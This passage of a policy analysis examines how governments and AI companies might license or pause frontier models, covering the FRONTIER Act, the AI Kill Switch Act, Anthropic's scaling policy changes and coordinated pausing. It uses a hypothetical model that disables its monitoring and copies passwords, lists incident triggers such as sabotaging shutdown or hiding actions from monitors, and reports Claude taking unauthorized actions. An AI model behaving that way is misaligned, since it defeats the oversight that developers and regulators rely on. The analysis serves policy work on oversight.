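The 77% figure therefore applies to the easier cases. Licensing officials couldn't skip the applications they felt unsure about, and those would need the most attention. But they would have months to study a safety case and could ask for new experiments. Some disagreements in the study had simple causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal, and a careful procedure could reduce those.

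An authority short of experts might want to use AI for this work. The best model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Most models scored close to chance, including some that were among the best at other tasks. The study used only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the models are hard to rank. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers, and note that Fable 5 already scored 69% on pairs that answered different questions.

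Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. TASTE didn't test models on that exact task, but its results are a reason to give such reviews little weight for now.

### A standard that nobody can meet

A licensing law could require Larkfield to rule out misalignment with confidence. According to METR's assessment, Anthropic's August report would have failed that standard, and other developers would probably have failed too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

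A strict licensing law would then pause every developer it covered until researchers found better methods. It would stop Larkfield even if Larkfield's model were harmless. Some supporters of licensing would welcome this, but legislators who expected most careful applicants to succeed would have passed a much stricter law than they intended.

A lower standard could require only that an independent reviewer think the risk is probably low. Anthropic would have met that standard in October. But its licence would have certified mainly that its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It would have been much weaker evidence that the company could control a more capable model.

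One way out is to ask for stronger evidence as the possible harm increases. For Larkfield, such a rule might look like this:

| If its safeguards failed, the model could | Larkfield must provide | Could a developer provide it today? |
|---|---|---|
| do little serious harm | thorough capability tests, with a margin for better methods | Often |
| help people cause a catastrophe | tests of all the safeguards together, and proof of strong security | In part |
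| cause a catastrophe itself, and might defeat its safeguards | reliable evidence that it is aligned | No |

This would let harmless models through and stop only those in the bottom row and those in the middle row without good enough safeguards. But it would be hard to decide which row a model belongs in, and Larkfield would have a strong incentive to argue for the top one. The dispute over Anthropic's early warning threshold shows that a company and its reviewers can disagree about this even when they have seen much of the same data. An authority could put doubtful cases in the stricter row, but then more models would face a demand that nobody can meet.

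Supporters of a firm rule can also reply that developers lack good evidence partly because nobody requires them to produce it, whereas the FDA does require it of drug companies. The framework scores support this for some kinds of evidence. The gap between typical and best practice was largest in governance, where a company can set up an internal audit or name the person who can stop a release without a scientific breakthrough. A licensing law could probably close much of that gap quickly. It might do less for risk analysis, where even a company that copied every best practice would score only 39%. A deadline also can't guarantee that anyone will discover how to distinguish an aligned model from one that is pretending to be aligned.

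Strong incentives can also produce misleading evidence. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. If a licence worth billions of dollars depended on those benchmarks, developers would have even more reason to train for them. An authority could reduce this problem with secret tests, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

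Cotra wants enforceable standards eventually, but thinks it is too early to verify companies' present claims because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She would first have companies and outside investigators publish far more evidence, so that competitors could copy methods that work and independent scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the companies. A government could follow that order by making developers disclose their evidence now and setting a pass mark later. But if other developers are speeding up as METR thinks Anthropic is, some could have models in the bottom row of the table before the government sets a pass mark.

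## How would a government order a pause, and how would it end?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it sets out the process almost day by day. A bill that Anthropic circulated in October uses a similar test but leaves the decision to a judge. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after certain incidents.

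Under all three, a developer may continue until the government can identify a danger or an incident. A true conditional pause would also stop a developer that had failed to show its model was safe.

Larkfield, the fictional developer, has trained its new model with 3×10^26 operations, so section 8 covers it. Engineers are already using the model to write software, and the company plans to release it next month. During ordinary work, the model switches off a monitoring program and copies a set of passwords, and nobody knows why. Larkfield's independent verifier concludes that the model may soon escape the company's control and refers the case to the Secretary within the 72 hours the bill allows.

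### What the Secretary must find

The Secretary has to find that Larkfield's development, release or internal use of the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The possible harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with help that isn't publicly available;
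- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary must give the facts and reasons in writing. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, officials must apply them first and attach the results. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would probably know more about the technology, but may act without that official's agreement.

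The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which could mean that the risk has to exist now but the disaster doesn't have to be close. On that reading, the Secretary could act against a model that would give a terrorist useful help, even if nobody is likely to attempt an attack for years. Larkfield's lawyers would reply that almost every risk from an existing model is "present", so this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless. They would also note that Congress called the section "emergency orders". Their argument seems stronger, but nobody can be sure how high the threshold is until a court decides.

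### What an order can stop

An order can halt all work on the model or only part of it. The Secretary could forbid Larkfield's engineers to use the model to build its successor, but let a small team study it in an isolated data centre. That exception would matter because Larkfield may have to run the model to find out why it switched off the monitoring program. An order can also make use of the model conditional on safeguards, for example by allowing internal use only while a second monitoring system is running.

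Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also applies to every modified version of the model, so Larkfield couldn't avoid it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The order also applies to any model Larkfield later develops and trains largely on the halted model's answers, even if that training uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. If Larkfield had trained a model on those answers before the order arrived, the Secretary would have to name that model separately.

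The order binds Larkfield's affiliates and anyone who buys the business. It also binds outsiders who know about the order and help Larkfield break it.

### The first 45 days

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. Larkfield normally gets a warning first, with a chance to fix the problem and argue its case. If the danger is too immediate for a warning, the Secretary can issue the order at once, but must explain the decision in writing and promptly afterwards give Larkfield a chance to fix the problem.

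The table shows the slowest timetable that the bill allows if Larkfield asks for a hearing.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately. |
| 10 | Last day for Larkfield to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the hearing, 30 days after the request |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. |
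| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it. |
| 225 | A renewal for the full 90 days lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it again. |

The Secretary can't issue a final order before deciding the hearing. If that decision comes on day 40, the Secretary has only five days left to issue the order. An earlier decision allows a little more time, because the provisional order then lapses seven days after the decision. If Larkfield asks for a hearing on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31 and issue any final order by day 38. If Larkfield doesn't ask for one, the Secretary can issue the final order between the hearing deadline and day 45.

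Five days is enough if officials write the finding during the hearing, but it is very little time if the hearing changes their view of the danger or they still have a technical assessment to finish. If they missed the day-45 deadline, Larkfield could start using the model again, whatever the hearing had shown. A final order is possible only while a provisional order is in force, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

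At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give Larkfield all the information behind it. The bill doesn't define "adequate". An officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing, so the department can judge its own case.

Larkfield can challenge the provisional order in court only by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore shut Larkfield down for 45 days before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order. If the Secretary never issues a final order, no judge will consider that question. The Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, but committees of Congress receive a copy within three days.

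### How the order ends

Larkfield can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have assessed the danger differently.

Larkfield will probably get its model back sooner by fixing it. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and must describe a remedy if one could remove the danger. The Secretary has to lift the order when Larkfield meets the criteria, or when the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Larkfield can apply at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. After a refusal, the Secretary can reject a later application without a full review unless it includes new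 facts.

A final order also ends after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, so a halt could last for years, but the Secretary would have to justify it about four times a year.

Suppose that by day 135 Larkfield still doesn't know why the model switched off the monitoring program. The model hasn't done it again, and officials can no longer show that a catastrophe is imminent. The order lapses, and engineers can use the model again. A conditional pause would keep the model switched off until Larkfield had found the cause and shown that the repair worked.

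### The cost of disobeying

A developer that breaks an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Larkfield ignored a final order for its full 90 days, it could owe $900 million. If it also ignored the provisional order for 45 days, the total could reach $1.35 billion.

The penalty might not by itself stop a very profitable company. Larkfield earned $6 billion last year, or about $16 million a day. If the new model earned as much, the company could pay the penalty and have about $6 million a day left, although the cost of running the model might use that up.

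The bill's other penalties would make it harder for a chief executive to treat breaking the order as a business expense. A court must order Larkfield to comply once the government shows that the company has broken the order or is about to. Anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order, or directs someone else to, can go to prison for up to ten years.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. The government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The draft leaves out the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the FRONTIER Act covers.

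Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

The main difference for Larkfield is that under the FRONTIER Act the model would stop on day 0 and the argument would come later, while under Anthropic's draft the engineers could keep using it until the judge ruled. Judges can act quickly in an emergency, but this one would have to understand a technical dispute in which even the developer doesn't know what went wrong. The draft would protect Larkfield much better against an official who is careless or has a grudge, but it would protect the public less if the model really was about to escape.

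Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework.

Both bills would also stop other parts of the government from halting a model by other means. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, CNA reported. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any restriction that broke this rule.

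The clause would protect Larkfield if, for example, an agency cited an imminent catastrophe but used an unrelated law to avoid a hearing. It might not protect the company if an official gave a different reason. The government could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, and say it was concerned about foreign access to the technology. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The clause could therefore encourage officials to describe a danger as less urgent than they believed.

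The clause would probably allow a licensing law, because an authority can refuse a licence over incomplete evidence without claiming that a catastrophe is imminent.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act relies on things that a model has already done. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after a "covered incident", which, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, could include a model:

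- sabotaging an instruction to shut down;
- hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system;
- changing its own safety restrictions without permission;
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights;
- pursuing a goal that its developer never intended.

Unintended behaviour that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. That is much less harm than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires, but the harm must already have happened.

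Officials would find these triggers easier to apply, since they could check whether a model had disabled its monitoring without estimating the chance of a disaster. But the Act would not yet cover Larkfield's model, which hasn't been released and so has earned nothing from customers. The Act covers a system only if a company offers it to outsiders, training it would cost more than $100 million in computing at normal cloud prices, and it earned at least $500 million in the previous year, Broadband Breakfast reported. A newly released model might stay outside the Act for its first year, when people know least about it.

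The FRONTIER Act's power applies to unreleased models, so in principle it could have covered the OpenAI model behind the July breach at Hugging Face, if that model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Secretary would still have needed evidence that the danger went well beyond one company's computers.

Developers would operate the "kill switch" themselves, so they would have to be able to carry out an order, for example by refusing new requests, blocking users, reducing the model's computing power or disabling one ability. They might also have to move customers to an earlier version. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials could start with a narrow restriction. The developer would have to keep the weights and records and confirm that it had obeyed, and officials could inspect its premises. The penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million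 a day, or $1.8 billion over 90 days, which is more than Larkfield earns in that time.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough in a real emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argued that officials are "far more likely" to misuse it or create problems that nobody can anticipate. He also worries about a "false baseline of safety", where companies do what the law requires and then stop competing to be safer.

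His point about speed is a good reason to make developers prepare in advance, as the Act does, because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. The worry about a false baseline applies to almost any safety rule, and it is weaker here because the Act requires developers to be able to shut a model down, which a careful company would want anyway.

### Should the government have to show danger?

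A mistaken halt can do a lot of harm. Once Larkfield's customers depend on the model, a sudden shutdown could interrupt hospitals and banks as well as the company's own business. The order may take effect before a hearing and long before a court can review it. These risks are the best argument for requiring evidence of serious and urgent danger before ordering a halt.

A lower bar might also make developers less honest, and Section 8 depends on what companies and verifiers report. If every worrying report could lead to a shutdown, Larkfield's staff would have a reason to describe the missing passwords as an ordinary software fault. And if a government could halt any model that its developer can't prove is aligned, it could currently halt all of the most capable models at once.

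If a pause order requires strong evidence, the government may get that evidence too late. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one, so officials who relied on similar methods could miss the danger and have no grounds for an order.

Even when people notice a problem, it may not be urgent enough for the Secretary to act. If Larkfield's verifier finds that the safeguards are inadequate but that no catastrophe is close, the Under Secretary can demand another assessment, but the Secretary can't use section 8. Fathom wants new government powers to fill this gap.

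Fathom seems right. A high standard of evidence makes sense for an order that shuts down a widely used model without warning, but lawmakers could require less evidence for narrower orders, such as one that delays a new release by a month while the developer repairs a known fault. Nobody depends on the new model yet, and there is time for a hearing beforehand.

### Amodei's outline

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that goes well beyond his company's October draft. The outline covers risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on using new models to build their successors, and a way to slow development when safety falls behind.

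The government could block internal training as well as release, through a defined administrative process. In the last part of the plan, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements for each. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary otherwise hostile to the plan, the agency could then block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent risk.

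Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Parekh (2026) called the combination "something close to a license to train" in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan.

Whether it would amount to a licence depends on who has to act first. If Larkfield couldn't begin a training run until the agency had confirmed that its safeguards were good enough, it would effectively need a licence. If it could begin unless the agency objected, the agency would have the power to order a stop, with a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act sets.

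Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He is rejecting a halt to the whole field, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But blocking one model until it meets stated requirements is a conditional pause. If the requirements were so hard that every leading company failed them, the result could look much like the general halt he opposes.

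The outline also differs from the October draft on state law. That draft would override some state rules, whereas Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him on this but asked what would make the testing and auditing rules enforceable.

### The 60 to 90 day wait

Amodei proposes that developers wait before using each significantly more capable frontier model to help build its successor. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work.

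The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor. Amodei said that models can't yet do this without human help but may be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

The wait might slow progress less than its length suggests, even though it applies to each new generation of models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The 60-day rule causes a total delay only about twice the length of one wait because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which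 is only slightly worse.

This result depends on the forecasting model, and nobody has tried such a rule. But the explanation is convincing as long as each AI model is only a little better than the last. A wait would slow research more if a new model were much better.

Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is well short of that. It could still be useful if outsiders tested the model during those 60 days and could stop its use if they found a problem. If they couldn't stop it, the developer could go ahead on day 61 with the problem unsolved.

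### Triggers and exit conditions

A law creating a true conditional pause would need to define what starts the pause, which work must stop and what ends it. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents, which includes theft of model weights, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model, could supply some of the triggers. The bill only requires developers to report these incidents, but a stricter law could have them trigger an automatic halt.

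For Larkfield, such a law might contain these rules:

| What starts the pause | What must stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The model disables its monitoring outside a test. | All internal use except study in an isolated data centre | Larkfield finds the cause, and an outside team confirms the repair with tests that Larkfield hasn't seen. |
| Someone steals the weights of a frontier model. | Training of more capable models | Larkfield closes the weakness and passes a simulated break-in. |
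| The model passes a capability threshold without the required safeguards. | Further training and release | Larkfield installs the safeguards and shows that they work together. |
| Larkfield's safety case is late, or the reviewer finds it inadequate. | Release of the model | The reviewer accepts a corrected case. |

Of the four rules, the one about the safety case most clearly shifts the burden of proof to the developer. If the law contained only the other three rules, Larkfield could avoid a pause by not looking very hard for problems. With this rule, missing or poor evidence is a reason to stop. The rule works only if the reviewer is competent and willing to reject a polished but empty document. Mowshowitz worries that any developer could game required risk reports if it wanted to, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another of its own.

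The conditions for ending a pause may be harder to write than those for starting one. Larkfield might never discover exactly why its model switched off the monitoring program, because researchers often can't explain a model's behaviour in detail. Requiring a full explanation could therefore keep the model out of use permanently, while requiring only 1,000 clean tests could let it return too easily, since it might have learned to behave well in tests. A reasonable compromise would be to let Larkfield use the model for less dangerous work under closer monitoring, and to remove the restrictions gradually as evidence of its safety builds up.

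The law would also need a rule for what happens if Larkfield says it has met the conditions and the authority doesn't reply. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary 14 days to answer an application to lift an order, but the order stays in force if the answer is late. A conditional pause could also keep the restrictions in place, but let Larkfield ask a court to force a prompt decision.

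## Do companies pause when their own rules say they should?

Some frontier developers wrote conditional pauses into their own safety frameworks long before any law required them. Anthropic had already dropped its firmest promise to pause when, in 2026, it and OpenAI both held back models over safety concerns. Both companies apparently did so by choice, not because a written rule required it.

### If-then commitments

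An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have matching safeguards ready if a model reaches a named capability, and to stop if those safeguards aren't ready. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, it won't release that model or train a stronger one until its filters pass a stated test. The promise requires almost nothing of the developer until a model reaches that capability.

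In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared these commitments to an early version of a product that a company tests and improves. He argued that waiting for mature research could take decades, so critics should worry less about how rigorous the first drafts are and more about how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions. That is fair for a first draft, but the freedom to revise a rule also lets a developer weaken it just before it applies.

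Developers have left themselves different amounts of discretion over whether to pause. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development for those with "Critical" capability, but it could relax these requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or release on hold, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, promised in 2024 to halt development if its models passed certain benchmarks before it had tests for dangerous capabilities. Magic's promise was narrow, but an outsider could check it more easily than the other two.

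In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the Charter doesn't define which projects would qualify or what counts as close.

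### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's original September 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

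Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the strict safety requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that this situation had not yet arisen.

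In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
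- **Cost.** One company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected that option as contrary to the policy's purpose. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than making it meaningless, but customers and governments that had relied on the old wording lost the same protection either way. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments.

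The old policy pushed Anthropic to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company activated in May 2025 along with other safeguards. The policy's condition led to safeguards rather than a pause, which is how such a commitment should work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Even then, Anthropic was adjusting the standard. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the month the company activated those safeguards, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the security measures had to stop. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, rather than from the few employees who could steal a model. That may well be right, but the company needed only its own approval to change the standard. If an outside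 authority had been in charge of the standard, it would have had to agree first.

### What Anthropic promises now

On 2 April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added a sentence saying that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its specific commitments applied. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification. The sentence is still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July, alongside three commitments that depend on competitors:

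| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Does it apply today? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead | Probably not. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. |
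| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs | Probably not. METR found that even Anthropic's August report could not rule out misalignment. |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Possibly, but it doesn't require a pause. |

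Neither of Anthropic's two commitments that require a delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to consider pausing. This is when a promise to pause would disadvantage Anthropic most, and it looks a lot like the present.

The threshold for "highly capable" is also high, and a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting it. In version 3.1, the term meant roughly that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had helped to double the pace of progress. Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes.

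Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. The company can wait until the day a change takes effect to publish the new wording. About once a year it commissions an outside review, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

### What companies held back in 2026

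Anthropic has nevertheless held back an important model. On 7 April it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public because the model could attack computer systems. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how selected technology companies got access first so that they could strengthen their defences. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the company accepted a commercial loss that no regulator had required.

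Anthropic came closest to a conditional pause after its models broke into other organisations' systems. The company paused some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped developing some new features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before that work ended. The public learned of the pauses only afterwards.

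OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further:

- It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted this, and the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
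- It had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. The hold lasts until its filters against misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt.

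The training delay will probably have little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei (led by Lifland, 2026), estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The figure depends on the group's forecasting model, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and, when training starts in January, can use any better methods it has found. Its competitors also haven't agreed to wait.

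The estimate includes only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worth more than the estimated three days.

Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. METR's embedded team could perhaps check some of this, but Anthropic would still make the decisions.

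Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, which described a delay of "more than a month" to improve protection against theft. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement look more like publicity, but it also makes the delay more credible, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to be very costly, although some index funds had to buy the shares that day.

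### Coordinated pausing

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing to reduce this problem. As Felstead describes it, the scheme works like this:

1. **Test.** Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
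3. **Notify.** The other developers learn that someone has found a dangerous model.
4. **Others pause.** They stop developing and releasing similar models too, and hold back related research.
5. **Investigate.** Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
6. **Resume.** Each developer restarts only when it reaches agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose Larkfield's model fails a virus test. Under the scheme, Pinmoor, an efficient start-up, must also stop work on its similar model, even if that model has not failed a test. Larkfield can then report its result without losing the market to Pinmoor. However, one faulty test could stop several companies, and Pinmoor would have an incentive to argue that its model wasn't similar.

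The scheme could rest on public pressure, private contracts or law. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each under American competition law, known as antitrust law:

| Version | Why developers would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public expects it, but nobody has promised anything. | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with each other. | High |
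| Shared auditor | Each has a separate contract with the same auditor, and stops when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. | Substantial, though an independent auditor with objective tests would help their defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders them to. | None |

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. But they normally skip this weighing and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, because such agreements are so likely to be harmful. A contract in which developers promise to stop building and selling models looks very much like a restriction of output.

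Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models, would probably survive a legal challenge. But companies may not want to risk a lawsuit. The federal government, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and defending a case is slow and expensive even for a company that wins. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

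Felstead suggests several remedies, including an amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Congress could add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process were transparent, limited in time and open to review. A court could still rule against a particular pause, but it would have to consider the safety benefits first.

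A second law could protect information sharing, as a 2015 act of Congress did for cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption for companies that share information or assistance to deal with risks from frontier models. This would make the notification step much safer. It probably wouldn't protect a company that then stops its own work, because stopping is neither information nor assistance.

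The antitrust agencies could act sooner than Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they could issue new ones with a safe harbour for AI safety. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement in advance. Neither step would stop a private company from suing, and a later administration could reverse either one.

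This is a problem for industry self-regulation. Developers can lawfully pause without an agreement, but nothing obliges them to do so unless they sign a contract, which might be illegal. A legal requirement would avoid both problems, but the pause would no longer be voluntary.

### Can the public rely on voluntary pauses?

Many people inside the companies don't think voluntary action is enough. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It argues that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, but they did not ask anyone to pause immediately.

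OpenAI responded that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, another post by Mowshowitz. Axios reported that Anthropic went further and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. In June, Anthropic had already called for leading labs to slow down or temporarily pause, days after it reportedly filed confidentially to go public, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

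OpenAI later matched the promise in Amodei's September essay to admit embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomed both commitments but found that neither company had provided the full employee-like access it had promised. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay's call to slow down, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. The administration has since moved some way towards Amodei's position. Amodei wrote in November that its White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. Admitting evaluators lets outsiders see what a company is doing, but neither company's promise obliges it to stop.

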